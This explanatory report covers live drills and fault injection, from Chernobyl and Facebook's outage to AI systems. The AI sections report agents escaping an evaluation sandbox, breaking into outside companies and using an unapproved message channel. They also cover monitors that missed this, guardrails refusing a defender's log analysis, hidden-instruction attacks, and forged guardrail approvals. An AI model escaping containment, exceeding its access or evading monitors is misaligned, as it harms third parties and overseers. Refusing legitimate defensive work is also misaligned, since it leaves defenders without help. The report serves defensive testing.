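In the early hours of 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine tested a safety function on reactor 4. If the plant lost its grid supply, the cooling pumps would need electricity until the diesel generators took over. The staff wanted to know whether a turbine whose steam had been cut off could power the pumps while it slowed down.

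The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) revised the agency's 1986 account, which had relied on a Soviet explanation that blamed the operators almost entirely. The new report put more weight on two features of the reactor's design.

In this type of reactor, graphite helped sustain the chain reaction, while the cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons that drove it. Steam absorbed fewer neutrons than water, so boiling could increase the power, which boiled more water and increased the power again. Other effects normally limited this feedback, but they became too weak when the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods.

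The control rods were also flawed. Each had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction in the lower part of the core grew stronger before the absorbing section could weaken it.

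The staff planned to run the test with the reactor producing 700 megawatts of heat. The power fell to 30 megawatts for reasons that remain unclear, and the operators could raise it only to 200. Xenon, a neutron-absorbing gas that had built up in the fuel, was holding the reaction back, and the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods. The water entering the core was close to boiling. The staff changed the test conditions on the spot instead of stopping.

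According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, the test began at 01:23:04, when staff cut off steam to the turbine and four of the eight pumps began to slow. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms registered a power surge, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. The rods needed 18 seconds to fully enter the core. At a steady speed, the graphite would have taken about three seconds to push out the water at the bottom.

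Experts still disagree about what started the surge. The IAEA thinks the slowing pumps probably contributed, by letting more water boil, and that the rods were probably decisive. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the water flow had fallen by only 10 per cent and that the power had not risen before the shutdown. Dyatlov had his own conduct to defend, but if he was right, the fault in the shutdown system was even more important.

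Engineers had discovered that fault three years earlier at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but did not make them. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, but the IAEA found that the test at Chernobyl had reproduced them in almost every detail.

Before a live test, somebody has to check that the method of stopping it will work in the state the test produces. A Netflix engineer can end an experiment by no longer making requests fail, but the staff at Chernobyl had to end theirs with an emergency shutdown that was dangerous in the conditions they had created. Staff also need to agree beforehand when they will stop. At Chernobyl, the reactor was at less than a third of its planned power, which was a good reason to stop.

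### The loss of Facebook's backbone network

*How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) reports that Facebook and the company's other services disappeared from the internet for about six hours on 4 October 2021. The company, now called Meta, had run live drills for years. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that an engineer's command, meant to check the capacity of the backbone network linking its data centres, had disconnected all of them. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

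A second safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites held the servers that told other computers where to find its services. If one of these sites lost contact with the data centres, it automatically withdrew the announcements that directed traffic to it. This is sensible when a single site has a bad connection, but with the backbone down, every site withdrew its announcements at once, and nobody could reach the servers even though they still worked.

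The engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because both the main network and the separate emergency connection were down. Many of their repair tools had also stopped working. They had to send people to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed the repair.

Facebook's drills did help with the restart. Power use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical equipment and caused new crashes. Staff had practised taking whole regions offline and bringing them back, and they restored the load gradually without another general failure. But the company acknowledged that no drill had simulated the loss of the backbone.

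A spokesman told Communications of the ACM that the company had nothing to add about the audit tool, so outsiders could not tell how it had been tested. An engineer can test such a tool without endangering the network by disconnecting its output, giving it a list of destructive commands and checking that it rejects each one.

Meta has since made its drills more severe. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes exercises in which engineers cut the power to an entire region of data centres without preparing it first. One worry was a circular dependency, in which each of two programs needs the other to be running before it can start. This rarely matters while both are running, but it can prevent a restart after a total power cut. The engineers also found that the shutdown signal could stop the programs that coordinated the shutdown, so some services never received it.

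Meta began the exercises on new regions not yet in service and on copies of live regions, then cut the power to the newest and smallest live regions before moving on to large ones. Most of the exercises have tested storage and databases, and Meta is still extending them to regions that serve live user traffic. They also simulate the loss of a single region, which is a different fault from losing the network that connects all the regions.

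### Announced and unannounced drills

If people know that a drill is coming, they may prepare for it and hide the fault, as when a technician loosens a relief valve before the recorded test. An unannounced drill avoids this, and also shows whether anyone notices the failure and whether the right people answer the telephone. It carries more risk, because staff may think the emergency is real and take drastic action.

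Google reduces that risk by telling its command centre about every test, but in one exercise the organisers brought down offices and several groups of data-centre machines without notice. Chaos Monkey picks machines at random, but engineers know the hours in which it runs.

An organisation that runs both announced and unannounced drills can measure how much the warning helps. Suppose staff restore a service in 20 minutes when they expect the drill and in 50 when they don't. They spend the extra half hour noticing the fault, finding people and working out what has happened. An emergency plan should allow for 50 minutes.

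For some faults, the day of a test matters more than whether it is announced, because a surprise test on a mild day would not reveal a pipe that freezes in extreme cold. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, more than 150 American generating units designated for black starts had outages, according to *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), a report by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. An earlier inquiry had recommended a study of whether unannounced tests, like those used in Texas, would improve reliability in extreme cold. None of NERC's nine new recommendations calls for unannounced tests, but one suggests testing in extreme cold where practical.

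Krishnan points out that either kind of drill is almost worthless if nobody fixes the problems it reveals. Drills also need to be repeated. Google discovered the 40-caller limit on its conference call only after more people had learned how to join. Excusing services that would fail is reasonable for a while, but each excused service has a known fault. If Google excused 10 services out of 100 and the other 90 passed, the exercise would have a perfect score, but a real disaster could still bring down the 10.

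### Whether live exercises prevent accidents

The best evidence for live exercises is the list of faults they have found. These include a generator that cannot energise a transformer on its route, though it would have passed the basic black-start test, and a conference line that is too small. Each is a specific defect that the people who find it can confirm and fix.

There is much less evidence about how many accidents the exercises prevent. Most accounts come from organisations that run them and can choose what to publish. Meta's account of its power cuts gives no outage rates from before and after. Every participant in FERC's study that had run wider black-start tests found them valuable, but FERC had sought out organisations with that experience. The drills may have helped Facebook restart smoothly after its outage, but nobody knows how the same staff would have managed without them.

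Accounts of chaos engineering may describe tests milder than a live exercise. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of publications on the subject, found surprisingly few that covered experiments on systems in real service, although such experiments are one of the method's main principles. Success on a test copy provides little evidence about the benefits or dangers of breaking the real system.

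A large company could measure the benefit of drills directly. Suppose it has 200 similar services and chooses 100 at random for regular drills. If undrilled services average one serious outage a year and drills halve that rate, the company can expect about 100 outages in the undrilled group and 50 in the drilled group after a year. That difference would be much too large to be due to chance. The company would have to count outages caused by the drills themselves.

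The same trial could not settle whether drills prevent rare disasters. If each undrilled service suffers a disaster once in 50 years and drills halve that risk, the company can expect two disasters in the undrilled group over the year and one in the drilled group. That difference could easily be chance, and the company would need decades of data from the same 200 services to tell whether the drills had helped.

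## Deployed AI systems that met outside faults

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco while hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were on the road. Waymo could not have caused an outage of that size to test how its cars would respond.

### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it can go and waits until someone answers, so this human approval step fails closed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced the check as a precaution early in its service and that it had been "effective during smaller outages".

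Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service. Waymo had 829 cars driving in the affected area between noon and 23:00. Some lights were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 17:00, the number of requests from the cars rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 17:55.

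The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, although Waymo points out that some of these had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In over 96 per cent of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to move it.

The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that one car can deal with one dark traffic signal, but much weaker evidence about the fleet, because all the cars relied on the same remote staff. Koopman's warning about power cuts described this shared weakness.

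### How the queue grows

Suppose that during a power cut each car needs one answer from remote staff for every 20 minutes of driving, and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. (These numbers are invented.) The staff can support 400 moving cars. With 600 cars on the road, 30 requests arrive each minute, so the queue at first grows by 10 a minute. It levels off when 200 cars are waiting, because waiting cars send no new requests and the 400 still moving send 20 a minute.

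| Cars in the area | Requests a minute if all are moving | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | Hardly any | Seconds |
| 600 | 30 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 1,200 | 60 | 800 | 40 minutes |

A drill with 300 cars would find nothing wrong, but with 600 cars the same staff, software and power cut produce a ten-minute wait. Waits rise sharply above about 400 cars, and a company can cross that threshold just by adding cars. A power cut that covers more junctions has the same effect, because each car then requests help more often.

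Real queues can be worse than this. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would explain. He also noticed in pictures of the jams that some taxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that cannot move until another car does.

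Waymo responded by adding an alert that tells staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and by letting staff mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In the example, if each car sent only one request an hour, 600 cars would send 10 a minute and the queue would disappear without extra staff. But both changes are specific to dark signals, so they might not apply if thick smoke or a faulty map made hundreds of cars request help at once. An alert based on the length of the queue would detect a surge from any cause.

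### Emergency services on hold

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency management departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had suspended the service, which stopped new journeys but did not clear the cars already in the road.

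The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building.

There had been a warning six months earlier, during an emergency on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. A timed test with several dispatchers calling at once could have shown whether the hotline had improved.

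SFMTA acknowledges that its records cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Its staff were also too busy to report every incident, so the true number of incidents was probably higher. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars at a hearing on 9 January. Waymo released the figure three weeks later.

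Koopman told Reuters that the blackout was "just a shot across the bow" and that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Insurance Journal). An earthquake could combine dark traffic signals with blocked roads and broken telephone networks, and without a connection the cars could not request help. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

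San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them, including some on real roads. State regulators have so far done less. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (14 August 2026) approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state. Commission staff had asked Waymo in May how it protects riders during major disruptions, and accepted its description of response teams, operational measures and messages to riders. The disposition mentions no test of these procedures and makes no finding about the December failure. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. Staff ruled this outside their remit because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles oversees safety on the road.

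### Two failures of Cloudflare's bot filter

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors and filters out hostile traffic. One filter uses a machine-learning model to score how likely it is that each request came from a person rather than an automated program, or bot. Website owners can block requests with suspicious scores. The model needs a file that lists the features it examines. Cloudflare automatically rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it across the whole network.

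Cloudflare (2025) describes how the filter failed on 18 November 2025. The fault began outside the filter, when Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. The change made the query that built the filter's feature file return duplicate rows. The filter normally used about 60 features and had room for 200, but the new file had more than 200.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one when the fault occurred. The new version crashed, and visitors saw an error page instead of the website. The old version kept traffic flowing but gave every request a bot score of zero. Site owners who used the scores to block bots therefore blocked many real people, while owners who did not use them noticed nothing.

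The old version's failure affected fewer people, and Cloudflare's engineers switched some services back to it during the outage. But a filter that keeps running and returns a wrong score can be more dangerous than one that crashes. If the old version's default score had meant "human", the same file would have let every bot through without an error message. A test that checked only for crashes, as the early fuzzing experiments did, would have passed the old version.

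An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers' traffic first showed errors, but engineers did not stop the faulty files until 14:24. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also went down by coincidence, and staff suspected an attack.

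Most customers could not log in to the control panel for their websites, because the login page used a Cloudflare service that the outage had disabled. Customers who were already logged in were unaffected. After engineers restored the file at 14:30, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the control panel until about 15:30.

Cloudflare promised to check files from its own systems as strictly as it checks files from customers, and to add more switches for turning off a feature across the network. It is also reviewing how each part of the software handles errors. A tester could find this weakness by giving each version oversized, empty and garbled files, then checking whether it runs and what scores it returns. These tests would cover many causes at once, so the tester would not need to foresee a change in database permissions.

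### Containment failure at OpenAI

AI companies test how well their models can break into computer systems, so that they know which safeguards the models need. They run these tests in isolated environments and turn off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so safety depends heavily on the isolation.

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of their isolated environment. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack either. OpenAI (2026) had considered the environment highly isolated, with no direct internet access and a single internal service for installing software. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had "tested and validated" the isolation, but those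 tests had not revealed the software flaws that the agents found.

The technical report by OpenAI shows that people noticed signs of trouble several times before they understood the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unapproved message channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July the leaders of the incident response were still unaware of the channel |
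| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff took it offline and made repairs, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unidentified system of AI agents had broken in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data |
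| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI led to a new investigation | Staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July |

Containment had failed again on 8 July, the day after the evaluations resumed. OpenAI's next alert came 11 days later, by which time Hugging Face had detected, contained and announced the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders therefore know about the earlier warnings mainly from OpenAI.

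OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the calculation shows that the monitors can catch this attack and is much weaker evidence that they would catch a different one. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the evaluation continue.

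Shutting everything down took more than a week. OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running and stopped it.

### New rules and paused training

OpenAI is adding separate layers of network isolation, so that compromising one service is not enough to get out. It is also building tools that use its own models to regularly attack the isolation and look for weaknesses. When models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, are given tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by reward), OpenAI now requires their written reasoning to be monitored.

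For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under such a rule, the uncertainty on 27 June would have been a reason to stop. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds, so that the system would fail closed. An agent could still have up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause, because OpenAI's target for notifying staff is also 30 minutes. An agent making one attempt a second could make thousands in that time.

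OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the security of its research systems. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company reported significant costs and delays to its research.

### Anthropic's search of old tests

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to attack fictional targets in isolation. A configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Valverde's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached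 Three Companies* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner.

The incidents occurred between April and July, so the earliest may have gone unrecognised for about three months. According to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), two of the three organisations had not noticed the incidents either. Without the search, these failures might never have appeared in any incident record.

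Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. The known failures came from faulty configurations, so this figure does not measure how often a correctly isolated environment fails. If only 100 runs had the fault, for example, the rate among them would be 3 per cent. The review could also have missed other kinds of failure. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the reviewers looked specifically for signs that a model could reach the internet.

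A simple proof test could catch this configuration error. Before each evaluation, a program inside the environment would try to reach a harmless outside address, and the evaluation would start only if the attempt failed. OpenAI's environment might well have passed this test, because it had no direct connection to the internet. To find its weakness, people or another AI system would have had to search much harder for flaws that nobody had listed.

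Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations and notified the three organisations. It later paused some training and reorganised its safety work, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database.

### Refusals during an emergency

Hugging Face detected the July attack partly by using a language model to sort through its security alerts, several of which together pointed to an intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried leading commercial models for this work, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests, which included real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quotes Hugging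 Face's later statement that they "refused a large part of that work".

This was a spurious trip during a real emergency. The guardrails are meant to keep attackers from getting help, but an attack log contains the same commands whether an attacker or a defender submits it. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The delay could have been much longer for a company without the equipment or staff to run a large model itself.

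A low average rate of false refusals can hide this problem. Suppose a commercial model receives a million harmless requests a day and wrongly refuses 1,000 of them, or 0.1 per cent. One day, a company under attack sends 50 more harmless requests, and the model refuses 40 of them. The overall rate rises only to about 0.104 per cent, even though the model refused 80 per cent of the company's requests.

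Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. It does not argue for removing the guardrails, which would also help attackers. A provider can also verify defenders in advance and give them fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. Defenders can test either arrangement ahead of time by giving the model the log of an old attack and checking whether it completes the analysis.

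## Fault-injection experiments on AI agents and their safeguards

The failures at Waymo, Cloudflare and OpenAI became known only after they caused trouble. Researchers have begun to cause similar faults on purpose, mostly in experiments published in 2026. They delay a tool's reply, cut a message short or alter a number inside the model.

### Faults in tools and services

An agent that books flights sends requests to other programs, called tools, and acts on their replies. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on 20 simulated tasks, such as booking a flight or arranging a meeting. The agents used two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. A program checked the final state, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed seat.

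Of the 1,280 runs, 320 compared different faults, with 80 runs for each kind or mixture. Agents completed 79 of the 80 runs when tools timed out, 78 when replies were incomplete, and 75 when a service refused requests because it had received too many. Gupta concludes that refusals do the most damage, but a gap of four runs in 80 could easily be chance. Rewording the tasks, rather than injecting faults, caused a larger drop, from 96.9 to 88.1 per cent.

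Retrying can fix only temporary faults. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based their injected faults on 57,240 discussions in 1,774 public code repositories for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. A language model sorted the discussions by fault type and duration. In the resulting mixture, 91 per cent of faults were permanent. People tend to report faults that last long enough to reproduce, so Iannillo and colleagues treat the mixture as a severe test rather than a picture of everyday service.

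One fault-injection study included 1,350 trials, using 25 tasks, three agent programs and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models (20 billion and 120 billion parameters). In the 450 trials with faults, the average task-completion score was 3.23 out of 10, compared with 8.08 in matching trials without faults. The agent still finished and gave an answer in 93 per cent of the faulted trials, so a test that checked only whether the agent finished would have missed most of the damage.

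The paper's subtitle claims that larger scale does not make models more fault-tolerant. The two models kept nearly the same share of their normal scores, with an estimated difference of less than one percentage point, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 39 points worse for the larger model to 37 points better. The larger model also met more faults per trial, 4.6 compared with 3.9. Two models from one family are not enough to show whether larger models in general tolerate faults better.

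*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) examines how agents behave when a tool fails. Its program records a normal run, repeats it with one tool reply changed, and can then repeat the same fault with a repair in place. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents, built on four models, in 120 cases covering 12 kinds of fault. To pass, an agent had to handle the fault properly, for example by reporting a timeout instead of inventing the missing figure. The table gives the combined results for all five agents.

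| Type of fault | Examples | Cases passed, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or altered call | Timeout, refused permission, changed format | 184 |
| Bad data in a normal-looking reply | Old figure, answer to a different question | 95 |
| Hostile content | Hidden instruction, false claim | 184 |

In one case, the agents had to give India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion with its year. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current.

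Mazumder and Lia found that retrying raised the weakest agent's success rate on some failed calls from 30 to 100 per cent. When the data was out of date, the agent succeeded in three or four cases in ten whatever repair they tried, and retrying would only return the same outdated figure. They wrote the bad-data cases themselves, so the results do not show how often such errors occur in real use.

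A lost reply, like a crash, can leave an agent without confirmation that its request took effect. After the crash experiment, Xu tested lost and late replies. Each of the simpler designs repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full design never did. The simpler designs repeated every alert and every ticket update, but never a change to a case's status. Regardless of what the agent did, the system holding the cases accepted a status change only if the case still had the expected earlier status, so it rejected the repeat.

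### Faults in messages between agents

Several agents can share a task, with one planning, another doing the work and another checking it. Zhou and colleagues tested three arrangements of agents on 100 tasks with three models, in more than 29,000 runs. They dropped, delayed or cut short some messages, replaced others with old ones, and changed the meaning of others. The task failed in 80 per cent of the 15,882 runs in which a planned fault took effect.

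Damaged messages were harder to notice than missing ones. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if work continues without any immediate sign of trouble. Among failures with complete records, 76 per cent of those caused by shortened messages were silent. When the evidence for a final decision was late or never arrived, no failure was silent.

In one run, a checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence did not support it. Although this strict scoring raises the failure rate, an agent that approves a correct answer without evidence could also approve a wrong one.

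An arrangement that sent a second copy of the evidence directly to the agent making the decision succeeded in 53 per cent of the faulted runs, compared with about 3 per cent for each of the other arrangements. Faults in the main path left the second copy intact. Among runs that had failed, switching to this arrangement rescued 19 to 27 per cent, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5 per cent. As with any backup channel, the agents could not recover the evidence when one fault reached every path.

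### Altered bits in the model

A fault can also begin in the computer that runs the model. A model's behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights, and a memory error can change one. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) picked a weight at random, flipped two of its bits and left them flipped for the whole run. They flipped two because the memory of modern AI chips can correct a single flipped bit.

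The experiments comprised 6,814 runs across three models, with a fault in more than 4,300 of the runs. The tasks included smart-home commands, work that exposed the agent to hidden hostile instructions, and scenarios in which it could choose a harmful action. On the smart-home tasks, one model's accuracy fell only from 75.6 to 71.4 per cent, but its average output grew by half, mainly because it sometimes repeated one word or fragment until it reached a length limit.

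The security results varied by model. Each cell gives the rate without a fault, then with one.

| Model | Hidden instruction succeeded | Agent chose a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7%, 32.5% | 33.3%, 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6%, 3.0% | 5.6%, 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3%, 49.7% | 5.6%, 4.5% |

Harmful actions became more common in one model and less common in the other two. Rubey and colleagues want more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

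On average, random faults hardly changed how often hidden instructions succeeded. The researchers then took one fault that had let an attack through and repeated all the security tasks with it. Attack success rose from 31 to 43 per cent overall, and from 57 to 92 per cent in one group of tasks, while the model did its ordinary work about as well as before.

They chose this fault because it had caused trouble, so it is not typical. But an average can hide such faults. If one fault in 100 raised attack success by 12 points and the rest had no effect, the average would rise by only 0.12 points. Testing the model on ordinary work would not reveal the altered weight either. An operator could detect it by comparing the model's checksum, a short code calculated from all the weights, with that of the original model.

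### Task success and safeguards

Most of these experiments measured little besides whether the agent completed its task. This is weak evidence about safeguards, because an agent can complete its task while a safeguard is broken, and a working safeguard sometimes has to stop the task.

| Experiment | What it mainly measured | Evidence about a separate safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Completed tasks | None |
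| Iannillo and colleagues | Quality of the work | None |
| Mazumder and Lia | Whether agents handled faults properly | Effects of added repairs on one agent |
| Xu | Repeated, lost and unauthorised actions | A permission check blocked every invalid request |
| Zhou and colleagues | Completed tasks and silent failures | A checking agent accepted incomplete evidence |
| Rubey and colleagues | Completed tasks, cost and harmful behaviour | None, because the resistance to attack was the model's own |

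Xu made 100 requests whose permission was invalid or out of date. The fail-open design carried out all 100, and every design with a permission check refused them all. The simplest check did not measurably slow the program, while the full design, with its permanent records and recovery steps, ran at about a seventh of the speed. The check was working throughout these trials, so they do not show what would happen if it stopped responding.

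### Monitors and guardrails

Qin and colleagues measured a safeguard directly, using a simulated robot. Their filter, described earlier, stopped nearly all unauthorised actions and blocked none of 493 permitted ones. A separate monitor checked whether actions became unsafe after they had begun, and it detected 61.3 per cent of these violations. Two other designs filtered requests equally well but had no monitor, so they detected no violations after the robot started moving.

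The monitor's detection rate depended heavily on the type of violation. It detected 74 per cent of cases in which the robot moved too fast, 50 per cent of those in which the robot entered a forbidden zone, and only 25 per cent of those in which a person came too close. The overall rate also depends on the mix of violations, and the researchers injected six types equally often. If half of all violations involved a person coming too close and the other five types shared the rest equally, the same monitor would detect about 46 per cent.

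These rates may depend heavily on the simulation's settings. The researchers could set the detection rate to any value to study its effects, so 61.3 per cent is not an estimate for real cameras and force sensors. Other simulated tests of robots examine the agent itself. In SafeAgentBench, which Qin and colleagues cite, the most cautious system rejected only 10 per cent of hazardous tasks.

The faults in all these experiments affected the task, the messages or the model. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also interfered with a guardrail, a check that passes or blocks a request. They injected ten kinds of fault into five multi-agent applications, including one that drafts books, with 25 runs for each kind of fault and 25 with no fault. To imitate a broken guardrail, they overrode its verdict so that the record showed "pass" for a request it should have blocked.

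Five language models then read the record of each run and ranked the likely faults. Every model put a failed tool among its top three in at least 23 of 25 runs. None listed the overridden guardrail in more than one run, and they usually reported no fault instead, because a forged approval looks the same as a real one.

Some of the models also received the record of a normal run of the same task, but the record did not help them. Zhang and colleagues explain that the guardrail had passed the harmless request in the normal run too. This seems inconsistent with their description of the overridden requests as ones the guardrail should have blocked, so the test may have been impossible to pass in some cases.

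The models had no special training for this work, and a purpose-built monitor might do better. But any monitor would have to judge the request itself, because the record of the verdict looks normal. An operator can avoid this difficulty with a proof test, which means regularly sending the guardrail a request it must block and raising an alarm if the request gets through. The test works whatever caused the guardrail to fail.

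### A classifier that becomes slow

None of these eight studies slowed down or overloaded a classifier, but an invented example shows how a tester could do it. A company's agents propose ten actions a second, such as issuing refunds and sending emails. A classifier that can score 20 actions a second checks each one before it runs. For five minutes, the tester limits the classifier to four actions a second. The agents propose 3,000 actions in that time and the classifier scores 1,200, so the company needs a rule for handling the other 1,800.

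The tester first adds harmless imitations of dangerous actions, such as sending an invented customer list to an address the company controls. The classifier has to block them at its normal speed, or the tester could mistake an ordinary error for an effect of the slowdown. The tester also needs a matching run at normal speed. The agents' own record may be incomplete, so the tester needs another from the systems that receive the actions.

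| Agent's response to a late score | What to measure |
|---|---|
| It waits | The longest delay and the time to clear the queue; whether a time limit elsewhere lets actions through; whether agents send requests twice; whether actions are still correct when they run |
| It stops | Harmless actions refused; tasks left half done; whether the agent reports the problem or tries another route; whether work resumes afterwards |
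| It proceeds unchecked | Actions run without a score; imitation dangerous actions carried out; whether staff receive an alert; whether the record marks the unchecked actions; how soon checking resumes |

If the agents wait, 1,800 actions are in the queue when the classifier recovers. It then scores 20 actions a second while 10 new ones arrive, so the queue takes three minutes to clear. By then, an employee may already have issued a refund that an agent is still waiting to make. If the agents also resend late requests, the queue can keep growing after the slowdown ends, as it did in the overloaded database.

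Stopping prevents unchecked actions but can leave work half-finished. An agent might cancel a customer's old booking and then be unable to make the new one. The tester should therefore start the slowdown at several points in a task, including between two actions that must both be completed.

Proceeding keeps the service running, and the company can estimate the added risk. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier normally catches 95 per cent of those. In five normal minutes, an average of 0.15 dangerous actions get through. During the slowdown the average is about 1.9, or 12 times as many. This calculation doesn't cover an attacker who overloads the classifier to send dangerous requests while it is slow.

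The company could also combine these responses by letting agents look things up unchecked while holding payments and emails. If nine in ten of the late actions are lookups, only 180 would have to wait. The company would need a fixed list to separate the two groups, because the classifier is too slow. Some risk would remain, because a document an agent looks up can contain a hidden instruction.

The tester has to repeat the experiment many times. Even if no imitation dangerous action gets through in 60 independent runs, the chance of one getting through in any given run could still be nearly 5 per cent, by the same calculation as for relief valves.

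### What carries over from conventional software

Much of the fault-injection method also works for agents. A tester can intercept and delay a request whether a language model or an ordinary program sent it. Choosing faults that resemble real ones is still a problem, as shown by the mix of MCP faults, most of which were permanent.

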